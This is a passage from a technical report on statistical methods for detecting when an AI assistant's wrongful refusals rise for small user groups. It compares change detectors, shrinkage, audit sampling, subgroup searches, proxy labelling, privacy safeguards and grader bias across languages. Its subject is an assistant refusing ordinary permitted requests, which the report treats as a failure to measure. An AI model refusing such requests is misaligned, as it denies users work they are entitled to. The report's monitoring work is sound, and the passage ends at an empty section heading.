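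Audit sampling is again the fastest. An alarm at 36 refusals in 500 conversations gives less than one false alarm a year across 20 groups. This alarm would catch about half of the declining groups in week 11 and three quarters in week 12. But the operator doesn't know in advance which groups will decline, so it would have to grade 500 conversations from each of the 20, or 10,000 a week. It would also need a fixed baseline. If it compared each week with the previous four, the difference would never exceed 2.5 points, even though the refusal rate eventually triples.

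Shrinkage can combine data from related languages. In week 16, the estimate from one language's data alone is 6.7%, but a model that assumes the five languages change together estimates 9.7% from their combined 250 conversations. That assumption can also cause a false alarm. If one of the languages had stayed at 4%, the model would estimate 8.6% for all five.

The best published match for these comparisons is a simulation in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2012). They monitored 100 data streams with several detectors, each set to give one false alarm about every 5,000 steps. The table shows the average number of steps each detector took to detect a change.

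| Streams that change | Watch the most extreme stream | Add up all the CUSUM values | Assume about a tenth change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Watching only the most extreme stream is the fastest method when one stream changes and the slowest when all of them do. The detector that assumes a tenth of the streams change is never much slower than the fastest, so it suits an operator who doesn't know which kind of decline to expect. In another experiment, with 625 sensors on a grid, knowing how a signal fades with distance cut the detection delay from 78.3 steps to 25.6. Xie and Siegmund did not test what happens if the assumed pattern is wrong, and a wrong pattern would be a serious risk for an operator guessing which languages behave alike.

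Borrowing from other groups helps most when those groups have changed too. In *Large-Scale Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection via Shrinkage Post-Change Estimation*, Wang and Mei (2013) added shrinkage to a change detector. When all 100 streams shifted slightly, the best setting they tried cut the average delay from 104.8 steps to 11.1. When only 20 streams shifted, each by a larger amount, the best version, which ignored small estimated shifts, cut it only from 104.9 to 83.8.

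### What the choice depends on

How well shrinkage works depends on how closely the groups resemble one another, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the surgical records, Davis and colleagues found that the readmission model declined similarly for Black and White patients, but the pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage drug trials that shrinkage can predict results for subgroups better than standard estimates. But a drug's effect may well vary less across patients than an update's effect varies across languages. It seems safest to rely on resemblance only for estimating a group's rate, not for deciding whether to issue a warning, and to show the unadjusted rate beside the estimate.

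Choosing a method also means choosing between a guaranteed false-alarm rate and better use of prior knowledge. In simulations of 100 streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their method, which has a guaranteed false-alarm rate, with a Bayesian method that assumed each stream had a 50% chance of changing. When the data followed its assumptions, the Bayesian method reported changes much sooner and kept false discoveries below 5%. When no stream changed, it made a false report in 95% of runs, compared with 3% for the guaranteed method. Another Bayesian method with the same assumptions also made false reports in only 3% of runs, so not all Bayesian methods have this problem.

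Prior knowledge is easier to defend for estimating rates. *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023) found that hierarchical estimates improved faster than separate ones as data accumulated, whether or not the true rates differed. An operator has good reason to want the guarantee for alarms, which interrupt people's work, and accuracy for reports on how bad the decline is.

Whether constant extra grading is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed decline is. The small group sends 10,000 conversations a week, so the jump to 12% causes 800 additional wrongful refusals a week. Detecting it about two weeks sooner avoids roughly 1,700 of them. Grading 450 extra conversations every week takes 23,400 grades a year. If one such jump occurs each year, that is about 14 grades, or 70 minutes of a grader's time, for each wrongful refusal avoided. That could be reasonable for urgent medical questions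 but hard to justify for recipe requests. If jumps are rarer, the grading time per refusal avoided rises in proportion.

### A combined procedure

An operator can use each approach for the part it does best:

1. Run a change detector on each group's usual graded conversations, with a limit that gives one false alarm a year per group. For the small group, it detects the jump after 67 conversations on average, or about nine days.
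2. When a group's detector goes off, grade 500 new conversations from that group. Confirm the decline if at least 32 contain wrongful refusals. This happens less than 1% of the time if the rate is still 4%, about 92% of the time if it is 8%, and almost always if it is 12%.
3. Fit a hierarchical model with a group-by-time effect to the new grades and to everyone else's grades from the same weeks. If 60 of the 500 contain wrongful refusals, the estimate for the group is (4 + 60) / (100 + 500) = 10.7%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 13%. Report this next to the unadjusted 12% and the change among other users.

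Because the second step filters out most false alarms, the first step can use a looser limit. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, separate detectors with no correction for the number of streams raised a false alarm in 97% of runs where nothing changed. But when ten streams changed, these detectors identified eight of them after 61 steps on average, compared with 85 for the guaranteed method.

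With 20 groups, the operator would get about 20 false warnings a year, and checking them would take 10,000 grades. Fewer than one in a hundred would be confirmed, so the operator would make a false report less than once every five years. Grading 500 conversations from every group every week would take 260,000 extra grades a year. Confirming the jump takes nine days plus about 42 hours of grading, which several graders could share. The stricter detector takes about 17 days and does not confirm the jump.

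Two more kinds of detector would cover the other versions of the example. A detector on all traffic would show when groups share a decline, so the operator wouldn't have to run 20 separate confirmations. A detector on each family of related groups would help catch slow declines, but it would also add false warnings.

Dolin and colleagues propose a similar sequence for clinical models: detect a shift in the data, test whether performance fell, identify the affected subgroup, and then collect labels from it. They call identifying the subgroup an open problem. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) combines sampling and detection more closely, for an operator who can observe only one stream at a time and must keep choosing which. It assumes only one stream changes, so it applies to the lone decline but not the other two versions.

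### Why confirmation needs new conversations

The conversations that triggered an alarm can't also be used to confirm it, because an alarm occurs only when the data look bad. With the looser limit, an alarm after 50 conversations requires at least eight refusals, whatever the true rate is. An ordinary test of the same 50 conversations would put the probability of so many refusals at about 0.08%, so every alarm at that point would pass the test, including false alarms caused by a chance run of refusals. In a false alarm, the observed refusal rate of at least 16% would also badly overstate the true rate.

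Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the effect of this kind of selection on a rule that limits false discoveries to 5% at any date fixed in advance. When they instead reported at the rule's first alarm, it produced a false report in 91% of runs in which nothing had changed. A stricter version that allowed for the whole monitoring period produced one in 0.4% of such runs.

Grading new conversations removes the effect of this selection, as it does when an operator picks the worst-looking of 20 groups. But if a news event briefly changed what the group asked about, conversations from the same weeks that were not yet graded would also reflect that change, so it is better to include some from after the alarm.

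Most of the guarantees survive this combination, under certain conditions:

- The detector keeps its average time between false alarms if nobody changes past grades. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume earlier data stay the same. If the operator regrades old conversations with a new grader, it should restart the detector.
- Extra sampling need not invalidate a sequential test. The method of Chugg and colleagues allows sampling rules that change over time and differ between groups. If the operator adds the extra conversations to the detector, though, it must raise the limit to match the faster flow of data.
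- The confirmation test keeps its error rate of less than 1% if the operator fixes the sample size in advance. To stop early, it could start a new betting test with a limit of 100, which would confirm a rate of 12% after about 90 grades on average. The estimate of the size would then be less precise.
- The hierarchical estimate has no comparable guarantee for a group that the operator picked because it looked bad. Its interval is reliable only if the prior is reasonable. Herlihy and colleagues also warn that simple confidence intervals around shrunken estimates can be too narrow, because the estimates are biased.

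| Approach | Data needed | Guarantee | Main failure | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical shrinkage | Existing grades from all groups | Lower average error if the model fits | Hides a group that declines alone | Estimating and reporting the size |
| Change detector | A steady flow of grades and a sound baseline | Average time between false alarms | Slow for tiny groups, no reliable size | Warning |
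| Audit sampling | Hundreds of extra grades per group | Known sampling error, with few assumptions | Cost and loss of privacy | Confirmation |
| Combined procedure | Existing grades, plus 500 after each warning | Limited false warnings and confirmations | Misses declines too small or slow to set off a warning | Routine monitoring of many groups |

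## Which groups to watch, and how to know who belongs to them

The calculations so far assume that the operator has a list of 20 groups and knows which one each user belongs to. In practice, operators have to choose the groups, and they often don't know which users belong to them.

### The case for naming groups in advance

An operator can list the groups to watch before it looks at any results, or it can search the data for users whose results got worse. The reasons for using a list are partly moral and legal, since discrimination law protects people by characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and a decline for one of these groups may be unlawful as well as harmful. A named group also makes it clear who is affected, so if an alarm concerns Tagalog speakers, the operator knows whom to warn and whom to hire as testers. Finally, a short list needs only a small statistical correction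 for multiple tests.

The number of groups grows quickly when the operator combines characteristics. Twenty languages, five age bands and two sexes make 200 groups, so the 5,000 conversations graded each week would average 25 per group. The 50 conversations in the running example would be split among ten groups of about five. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that audits with one fixed threshold for every group raise false alarms in small combined groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara instead uses a conventional test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups, and calculates the smallest gap that could be detected given each group's size.

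A list of groups can also omit the affected group. The Claude incidents mainly affected people who used a certain product or type of session, such as those who resumed an old coding session, and a demographic list would not have included these groups. *CIFA* (2026), an audit method for face analysis, compares accuracy across demographic groups, visual conditions and combinations of the two. An operator could combine language with product or session length in the same way.

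### SHIFT: is there any group that got much worse?

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present a search method called SHIFT. It compares a model's errors in an old dataset and a new one, and separates two reasons why a group's error rate might rise:

change in a group's error rate = effect of changed inputs + effect of changed outcomes

Changed inputs means that the group now brings different cases. SHIFT measures this effect by applying the old error rates to the new mix of cases. The rest of the change is due to changed outcomes, meaning that similar cases now turn out differently. For an assistant, a different mix of requests would count as changed inputs, and refusing questions it used to answer would count as changed outcomes.

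The procedure has four steps:

1. The user fixes a minimum group size, as a share of the data, and a minimum decline. SHIFT ignores anything smaller.
2. On one part of the data, it searches for a candidate group. For changed outcomes, it trains one model to predict errors in the old data and another to predict them in the new data. The candidate group contains everyone whose predicted error rate rose by more than the minimum. For changed inputs, it looks for a group whose mix has moved towards cases that the model often gets wrong.
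3. It tests each candidate group on data that played no part in the search. A significant result is evidence that at least one group of the required size got worse by more than the minimum.
4. It looks for variables that could explain the decline. A variable stays on the list unless the data show that it leaves too much of the decline unexplained.

In the last step, a long list of possible causes may only mean that the dataset was too small to rule more of them out.

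Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The two datasets had 7,468 and 6,515 records. The researchers set the minimum group size at 5% and the minimum decline at 2 points.

Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of change. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, the test for changed inputs no longer showed a significant decline in any group.

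A second experiment took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. SHIFT found that accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points for a group making up about half of the Louisiana data. Updating the model for that group alone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.730. Retraining for everyone also seemed to harm a different group, whose AUC was 0.418 afterwards, compared with 0.664 after the targeted update. The intervals for those two figures are wide and overlap.

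Both experiments found very large groups, so they provide little evidence about groups that supply 1% of the data. A simulation provides better evidence, with an affected group that made up 7.8% of 2,000 records, about 156 people. Overall accuracy fell by only half a point. SHIFT detected the changed outcomes in 56% of the simulated datasets, while two general tests for changes in data did so in 26% and 6%. Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum group size of at least 100 records. The small group in the running example takes two weeks to supply that many, and the search would use up some of those records.

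SHIFT can also find groups that are hard to describe. Singh and colleagues compared a toxicity classifier's accuracy on online comments that mention women with its accuracy on other comments. Accuracy differed by 1.3 points overall, but SHIFT found evidence of a group, at least 5% of the comments, with a drop of more than 5 points. The search used 768 numbers that represent each comment's text but have no plain meaning, so the researchers had to look through the comments, with help from GPT-4o, to see that the affected ones more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. An operator searching conversations would need to do the same before it could say who had been harmed.

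### Testing every readable combination

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) keeps groups clear by defining each one with a combination of readable attributes, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. Before deployment, its method, DriftInspector, lists every combination (called an itemset) that covers at least a chosen share of the training data. After deployment, it compares the model's performance on each group in a recent window of data with its performance in a reference window, and divides the difference by its standard error. It raises an alarm if the result is above 5 for any group.

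With a minimum share of 1%, a census dataset of 48,842 people produced 192,099 overlapping groups. The threshold is high because, with that many groups, nearly 10,000 would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance in every check.

The researchers tested DriftInspector by adding errors to randomly chosen groups in the census data. It missed 14.6% of these changes and raised a false alarm in 1.6% of the runs without added errors. The most accurate of seven detectors that tracked only overall performance missed 25.3%. DriftInspector's advantage was largest when the affected group was small.

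The threshold is too high for the small group in the running example. With a baseline of 16 wrongful refusals in 400 conversations, the group would need 19 in one week's 50 conversations (38%) to set off an alarm. Searching many groups hurts a betting test less, because its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. To detect a jump to 12%, it would need about 274 conversations when testing 192,099 groups, compared with 108 when testing 20, which still adds about three weeks.

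When groups overlap, one problem can show up as declines in many of them, and after an alarm someone has to recognise that these declines are the same problem. In a test on photographs of faces, the researchers blurred images from a group defined by four attributes. That group came only 17th in the ranking of declines, and many of the groups above it were its own subsets.

| | SHIFT | DriftInspector |
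| --- | --- | --- |
| How it forms groups | Learns a candidate group from part of the data | Lists all sufficiently common combinations before deployment |
| Correction for many tests | Small, because it tests one or a few candidates | Large, because it tests every combination |
| Meaning of the result | May need interpretation | Readable, but with many near-duplicates |
| Explanation of the decline | Separates changed inputs from changed outcomes | None beyond the group's attributes |

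SHIFT seems the better choice when only a limited number of conversations can be graded, because it uses less of its statistical power on unaffected groups. Both methods depend on what the operator records. For example, they could find a fault in resumed sessions only if the operator logged how long each session had been idle.

An operator can combine a list with a search by dividing the permitted false alarms between them. If the 20 named groups get half, the limit for each betting test rises from 400 to 800, and detecting the jump takes about 121 conversations instead of 108, a delay of less than two days for the small group. The other half goes to one SHIFT test, and the operator can add any group it finds to the list after confirming it. This seems worthwhile, since the delay is small and the operator gains some chance of finding a harm that nobody expected.

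### Finding out who belongs

The most direct way to learn who belongs to a group is to ask users. Not everyone will answer, but the operator of a busy assistant doesn't need everyone to. If a fifth of the small group's members answer and they write as often as the others, they will account for about 2,000 of the group's 10,000 weekly conversations, which is plenty for an audit sample of 500. But people who answer may differ from those who don't, for example by trusting the operator more or writing more fluently.

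Language is visible in the conversation, so a language detector can find most conversations in Tagalog. But if the group is people whose first language is Tagalog, the detector will miss those who write in English. Location has a similar weakness, since a country contains many groups.

A decline in quality can also change which language group a user is counted in. Someone who gets a refusal in Tagalog may try again in English, and the second conversation then counts towards the English-speaking group. If many people switch or leave, those who remain in the Tagalog group will be the ones who were refused less often. An operator can reduce this problem by assigning each account to a group before an update and keeping that label afterwards.

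US lenders and regulators have often used names and addresses as proxies for race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the final step scales each person's results to add up to 1. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a group, which is often false because relatives live near one another.

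In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names, with data from 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% had described themselves as Black. It labelled only 64.7% of self-described Black voters as Black, and most of the rest as White.

Some chatbots store users' names, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether ChatGPT's answers differ with the user's first name. An operator studying the effect of the name itself can group users by name without knowing anything else about them.

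A language model can also infer who users are from what they write. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B read chat histories stripped of everything that users stated about themselves. Its guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed members and false labels, where 1 is perfect. For country and gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages. When it named a country outside the study's cohort, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases, so people from less common countries may end up in the largest groups.

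Errors in inferring users' demographics also depend on the model. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was less accurate about the politics of conservative users, while o3 showed the opposite pattern. A small Llama model labeled no accounts as female.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose 30% of the people labelled as the small group belong to other groups. If the refusal rate rises from 4% to 12% for true members of the group and stays at 4% for everyone else, the rate among people with the label rises to 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6%. The operator therefore sees a rise of 5.6 points when the true rise is 8.

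The comparison group can contain wrongly labelled people too. Write v for the share of people labelled as the group who belong to it, and u for the share of people labelled as everyone else who belong to it. If the errors have nothing to do with refusals, then

observed uneven degradation = (v − u) × true uneven degradation

For a group that makes up 1% of users, u is almost zero, so v matters most. But v tends to be low for small groups even when the labelling method is good. A method might recognise 95% of the group's members and wrongly label only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly label 950 of the 1,000 members but also label 990 other people, so fewer than half of the people with the label would belong to the group.

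| Share of labelled people who belong | Rise the operator sees | Labelled conversations needed per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.0 points | 180 |
| 70% | 5.6 points | 320 |
| 49% | 3.9 points | 570 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for comparing two rates, with 80% power and one group tested. At 50 labelled conversations a week, the time needed to collect new data grows from under four weeks to more than eleven.

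Collecting more data with the same labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. *ℓBISG* (2026) includes a proof that when each person gets the most likely label, the estimate converges to the rate among people with that label, which can differ from the rate in the actual group. An operator can instead ask a random sample of labelled people which group they belong to, estimate v, and divide the observed rise by it, which here gives 5.6 / 0.7 = 8. The operator also has to divide the standard error by 0.7, so the correction doesn't recover the lost precision.

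Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap if the errors are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues compared car insurance prices, which in their data depended only on postcode, age and gender. Black voters' monthly premiums averaged $2.66 more than White voters' when race was self-reported. Mixing the groups through wrong labels would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with the proxy labels it was $3.42. The proxy uses addresses, and its mistakes followed the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, which was related to prices.

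The same could happen with an assistant. A model that predicts users' ages from their messages might label people who ask about arthritis as old. If the assistant then starts refusing medical questions, it will seem to refuse old people more often, even if it treats all ages alike.

Using probabilities instead of fixed labels doesn't solve this. In tests by Chen, Kallus and Mao (*Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2018), fixed labels generally overstated gaps between groups, and the size of the error varied strongly with the cutoff for assigning a label. Weighting each person by their probability of membership tended to understate the gaps.

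For monitoring, the operator should at least keep the labelling method the same. Suppose a group has had an 8-point gap since launch. With v at 70%, the gap appears to be 5.6 points. If a better labelling model raises v to 90%, the gap will appear to grow to 7.2 points, although the true gap is still 8 points. The operator can avoid this error by relabelling the baseline conversations with the new model.

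### Legal limits

The law sometimes prevents operators from collecting the data that a fairness check needs. Xin and colleagues report that US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also generally forbids them to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages. Regulators therefore used proxies to estimate applicants' race, and critics disputed whether these estimates could support penalties against lenders.

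EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other characteristics. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to other AI systems, which can include general assistants, and to the organisations that use them. It doesn't require them to check for bias.

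To meet the conditions, the operator must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, so it would probably have to consider paired probes first. It must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The deletion rule affects long-term monitoring, but the formula for uneven degradation needs only each group's totals, which the operator can keep without a record of who belonged to the group.

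Views differ on whether these limits are tight enough. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The digital rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

### Measuring groups without exposing people

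Operators can study groups without letting staff read messages or see individual labels. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used an automated system to classify a large sample of conversations. Quartz reports that only a language model saw the messages, and that the study used first names to estimate the share of women among users. According to Empirical Economics of AI, the researchers studied occupations by matching users to broad employment categories in a data clean room, a protected system that lets analysts combine datasets and take out only approved totals.

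Xin and colleagues also suggest using a trusted intermediary, an outside body that would hold the group labels, receive coded results from the operator and return only each group's rate. This suits insurers that are not allowed to ask about race, but it could be difficult in the EU because of the condition against passing sensitive data to other parties.

A common way to protect users' privacy is to publish nothing about groups below a minimum size. Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot, for example, used a minimum of 200 users. The small group in the running example would take at least four weeks to reach 200 graded users, so this rule would delay the discovery that the assistant has got worse for its members.

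Adding random noise to the data allows faster reporting, but adding it to people's answers about group membership can hide most of a change in a small group. In randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, people sometimes give a false answer at random, so no single answer reveals much. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of misstating their membership. Among 1,000 users, nine of the ten members report that they belong, but so do 99 of the other 990 people. An 8-point rise in the group's refusal rate would then appear as a rise of about 0.7 points among everyone who reports belonging.

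Adding noise to the totals does much less damage. Differential privacy, a formal standard for such noise, limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. Suppose each person contributes at most one graded conversation a week, and the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to the group's count of wrongful refusals. Whether one person was wrongly refused then changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most about 2.7. The noise raises the count's standard deviation from 1.4 to 2.0 in an ordinary week, and from 2.3 to 2.7 after the jump in wrongful refusals. The operator could still detect the decline, though more slowly. Protection weakens for people who appear in many weekly reports, because each report reveals a little more about them.

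## Whether every group's answers are graded equally well

Shrinkage, sequential tests and audit sampling all rely on the grades being correct. If a grader makes more mistakes with one group's conversations, none of these methods corrects them. Shrinkage pulls a small group's estimate towards the rates of groups that the grader understands better. Sequential tests can't separate a change in the grader from a change in the assistant. Audit sampling gives a more precise estimate of the rate based on the grader's mistaken grades, not of the true rate. Similar errors arise when a group starts asking different questions, or when some of its members stop using the assistant.

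### A grader update that looks like an improvement

Write p for a group's true rate of wrongful refusals. The grader's miss rate, m, is the share of wrongful refusals that it fails to mark. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of all other conversations that it marks by mistake. The operator then sees

measured rate = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model grades the conversations in the running example. It never raises a false alarm, and it misses 10% of wrongful refusals in every group. The operator then updates the grader, and the miss rate for the small group rises to 30%, perhaps because the new grader reads Tagalog less well.

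| Small group | True rate | Measured by the old grader | Measured by the new grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant unchanged | 4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Refusals jump | 12% | 10.8% | 8.4% |

If the assistant hasn't changed, the group's measured rate falls from 3.6% to 2.8%, which looks to the operator like an improvement of more than a fifth. Everyone else stays at 3.6%, so the formula for uneven degradation gives −0.8 points, as if the group had gained on the others. If refusals jump to 12% in the week of the grader update, the measured rise is 4.8 points instead of 8. If the betting test described earlier started that week with a limit of 20, it would take about 238 conversations to raise an alarm, compared with 73 under the old grader. At 50 conversations a week, the alarm would take nearly five weeks instead of one and a half.

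Even a low false-alarm rate can distort the measured refusal rate, because when 4% of conversations are wrongful refusals, there are 24 other conversations for each one. A false-alarm rate of 1% would add almost one percentage point to the measured rate. In the example, that would turn the false improvement into a slight false decline.

Changing the grader model can have much larger effects. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same answers. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice in regulated fields such as finance as unsafe.

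### How well graders agree with people

The most detailed evidence on languages comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes sent prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, mostly to test their safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. They disagreed with 18.9% of its grades in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, which included Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed with 5% or less. So an operator can't assume that grading is more reliable in more widely used languages.

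The grader missed some refusals because they were worded politely. The models tended to refuse less directly in Farsi, French, Korean and Japanese, where a blunt "no" can seem rude. Farsi refusals often opened with an explanation, but the grader detected refusals only at the start of an answer. In Kiswahili, the grader instead counted significantly more refusals than people did.

The Japanese results also show that a grader's miss rate can change when the assistant changes, even if the grader stays the same. Among 400 answers from each model, people counted 152 refusals by the first model and 224 by the second. The grader missed 85 of the first model's refusals (56%) and 74 of the second's (33%). An operator who replaced the first model with the second would have seen refusals rise by about 21 percentage points, when the true rise was 18. The human annotators could see the grader's verdicts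 as they worked, which may have made them agree with the grader more often.

Model graders look better in other studies. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human labels on 3,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Human annotators had a kappa of 0.67 with each other. With about 250 answers per language, chance alone would produce a similar spread even if GPT-4o graded all 12 languages equally well. In a separate check of 400 answers, GPT-4o was more often too lenient than too strict, labelling 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe.

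*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual writing and translation, compared the average score from three model graders with the average from three people. The correlation was about the same (0.77 to 0.80) in all three tiers of languages, from well-resourced to poorly resourced. But correlation doesn't detect constant errors. If the graders scored every Tagalog answer a full point too low, the correlation within Tagalog would be the same. The operator also needs the average difference between model and human scores in each language. *M-GATE* reports this difference overall and for each tier.

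#### Why agreement figures mislead when refusals are rare

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same correct answers in different languages, 25 in all. The average kappa between a model's verdicts across languages was only about 0.3. But kappa can be low even when a model's verdicts are nearly all the same, because chance agreement is then so high that a few differences push kappa towards zero. On one set of questions, for example, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers and still had a kappa of 0.14. The more worrying result is that GPT-4o rejected about a third of the correct summaries in another set.

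Raw agreement can make a grader look more reliable than it is when refusals are rare. For two of the graders that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, verdicts on whether financial and similar advice contained a refusal matched across six languages 99.9% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was zero, because there were almost no refusals to find. In the running example, a grader that never marked a refusal would be right about 96% of conversations. An operator should therefore measure miss and false-alarm rates for each group and be wary of a single agreement figure.

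#### Dialects

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. After the researchers rewrote the requests and answers in African American English, the models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. The rewriting followed fixed rules, and speakers in earlier tests had rated sentences made this way as only moderately natural, which may explain part of the drop. On pairs of texts that people had written, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American English version the higher average score, though some of those differences were tiny. The results suggest that dialect makes these models less reliable, but not that it always makes them harsher.

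#### Human graders

Human grades are the usual standard, but they vary too. In the joint exercise, a French annotator judged an answer detailed enough to help someone disable copyright protection, while the English annotator judged a similar answer too vague to be useful. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds about the same answer. The right grade can also depend on where the user lives. The Canadian team pointed out that copyright on T. S. Eliot's work expired in Canada in 2016, so some prompts meant to test for copyright violations were harmless there.

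Differences between readers affect a small group more because one person may grade all its conversations. If a stricter reader takes over, the group's scores drop at once, whereas replacing one of twenty readers hardly changes a large group's scores.

Researchers often don't check model graders against human judgment where the check would be most informative. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 published papers. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the grader with people or known answers in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight papers contained no such check, and three of those used model graders on low-resource languages.

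### When a group asks different questions

Even if the grader is perfect and the small group's refusal rate really does rise from 4% to 12%, part of the rise may come from a change in what the group asks about. For example, an outbreak of illness could lead the group to ask more medical questions just as an update makes the assistant stricter about them.

| Topic | Share of requests before | Share after | Refused before | Refused after |
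| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | 80% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Medical | 20% | 50% | 12% | 22% |
| All requests | 100% | 100% | 4% | 12% |

The reweighting described earlier, called standardisation, applies each period's refusal rates to one fixed mix:

standardised rate = Σ (fixed share of the topic) × (refusal rate for the topic)

With the old mix, the rate after the update is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 22% = 6%, a rise of 2 points. With the new mix, the rate before the update would have been 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%, so the rise is 5 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the decline for the requests the group used to send and the second for those it sends now. An operator who picks the mix after seeing the results can make the decline look more than twice as large, so the operator should choose the mix in advance or report both figures.

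Standardisation can miss changes within a topic. Within medicine, for example, the group might move from questions about vitamins to questions about drug doses, which the assistant refuses more often. Narrower topics would separate these questions, but 50 conversations spread over 20 topics average only 2.5 per topic. Sending stored requests from the baseline period to the new assistant holds difficulty constant without topic labels, but it can't show how the assistant handles subjects the group has only just started asking about.

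### Why a sound model can perform differently for different groups

A gap between groups at a single point in time doesn't prove that a model treats one of them badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) discusses evaluations that calculate a model's results separately for each group, which are called disaggregated evaluations. It shows that average performance will generally differ between groups even for an ideal model, one that gives the exact probability of an outcome that the available information implies.

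A model can be less accurate for one group even when it makes the best possible predictions for both. Suppose everyone in one group has a 10% risk of returning to hospital and everyone in another has a 40% risk, and nothing in the records separates the people within a group. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everybody, which is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. No model with the same information could do better for the second group, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make it worse for the first.

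An assistant may be less accurate for one group because that group asks harder mathematics questions. A wrongful refusal is by definition a refusal of a request the assistant should have answered, whoever sent it, so a lasting gap in wrongful refusals is harder to excuse than a gap in accuracy.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary one. The analyst reweights results from the whole population to match a group's mix of cases, then compares them with the group's own results. If they agree, the mix of cases explains why the group's results differ from the population's. In tests on US census data, people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance.

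A gap between groups can be unfair even when differences in what they ask explain it. If a model answers medical questions badly for everyone, and one group asks most of them, a comparison that controls for question type finds no difference even though that group suffers most of the harm. The model may be bad at medical questions because its developers had little data from that group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish such a poorly fitted model from a good one given harder cases.

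An operator can also control for too much. Almost nobody outside the small group writes in Tagalog, so controlling for language leaves almost nobody to compare the group with. Controlling for topic but not language makes more sense.

The formula for uneven degradation partly avoids this problem. If one group has asked harder questions since launch, the resulting gap cancels out. The problem returns if that group's questions later get harder.

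### Users who leave, give up or rephrase

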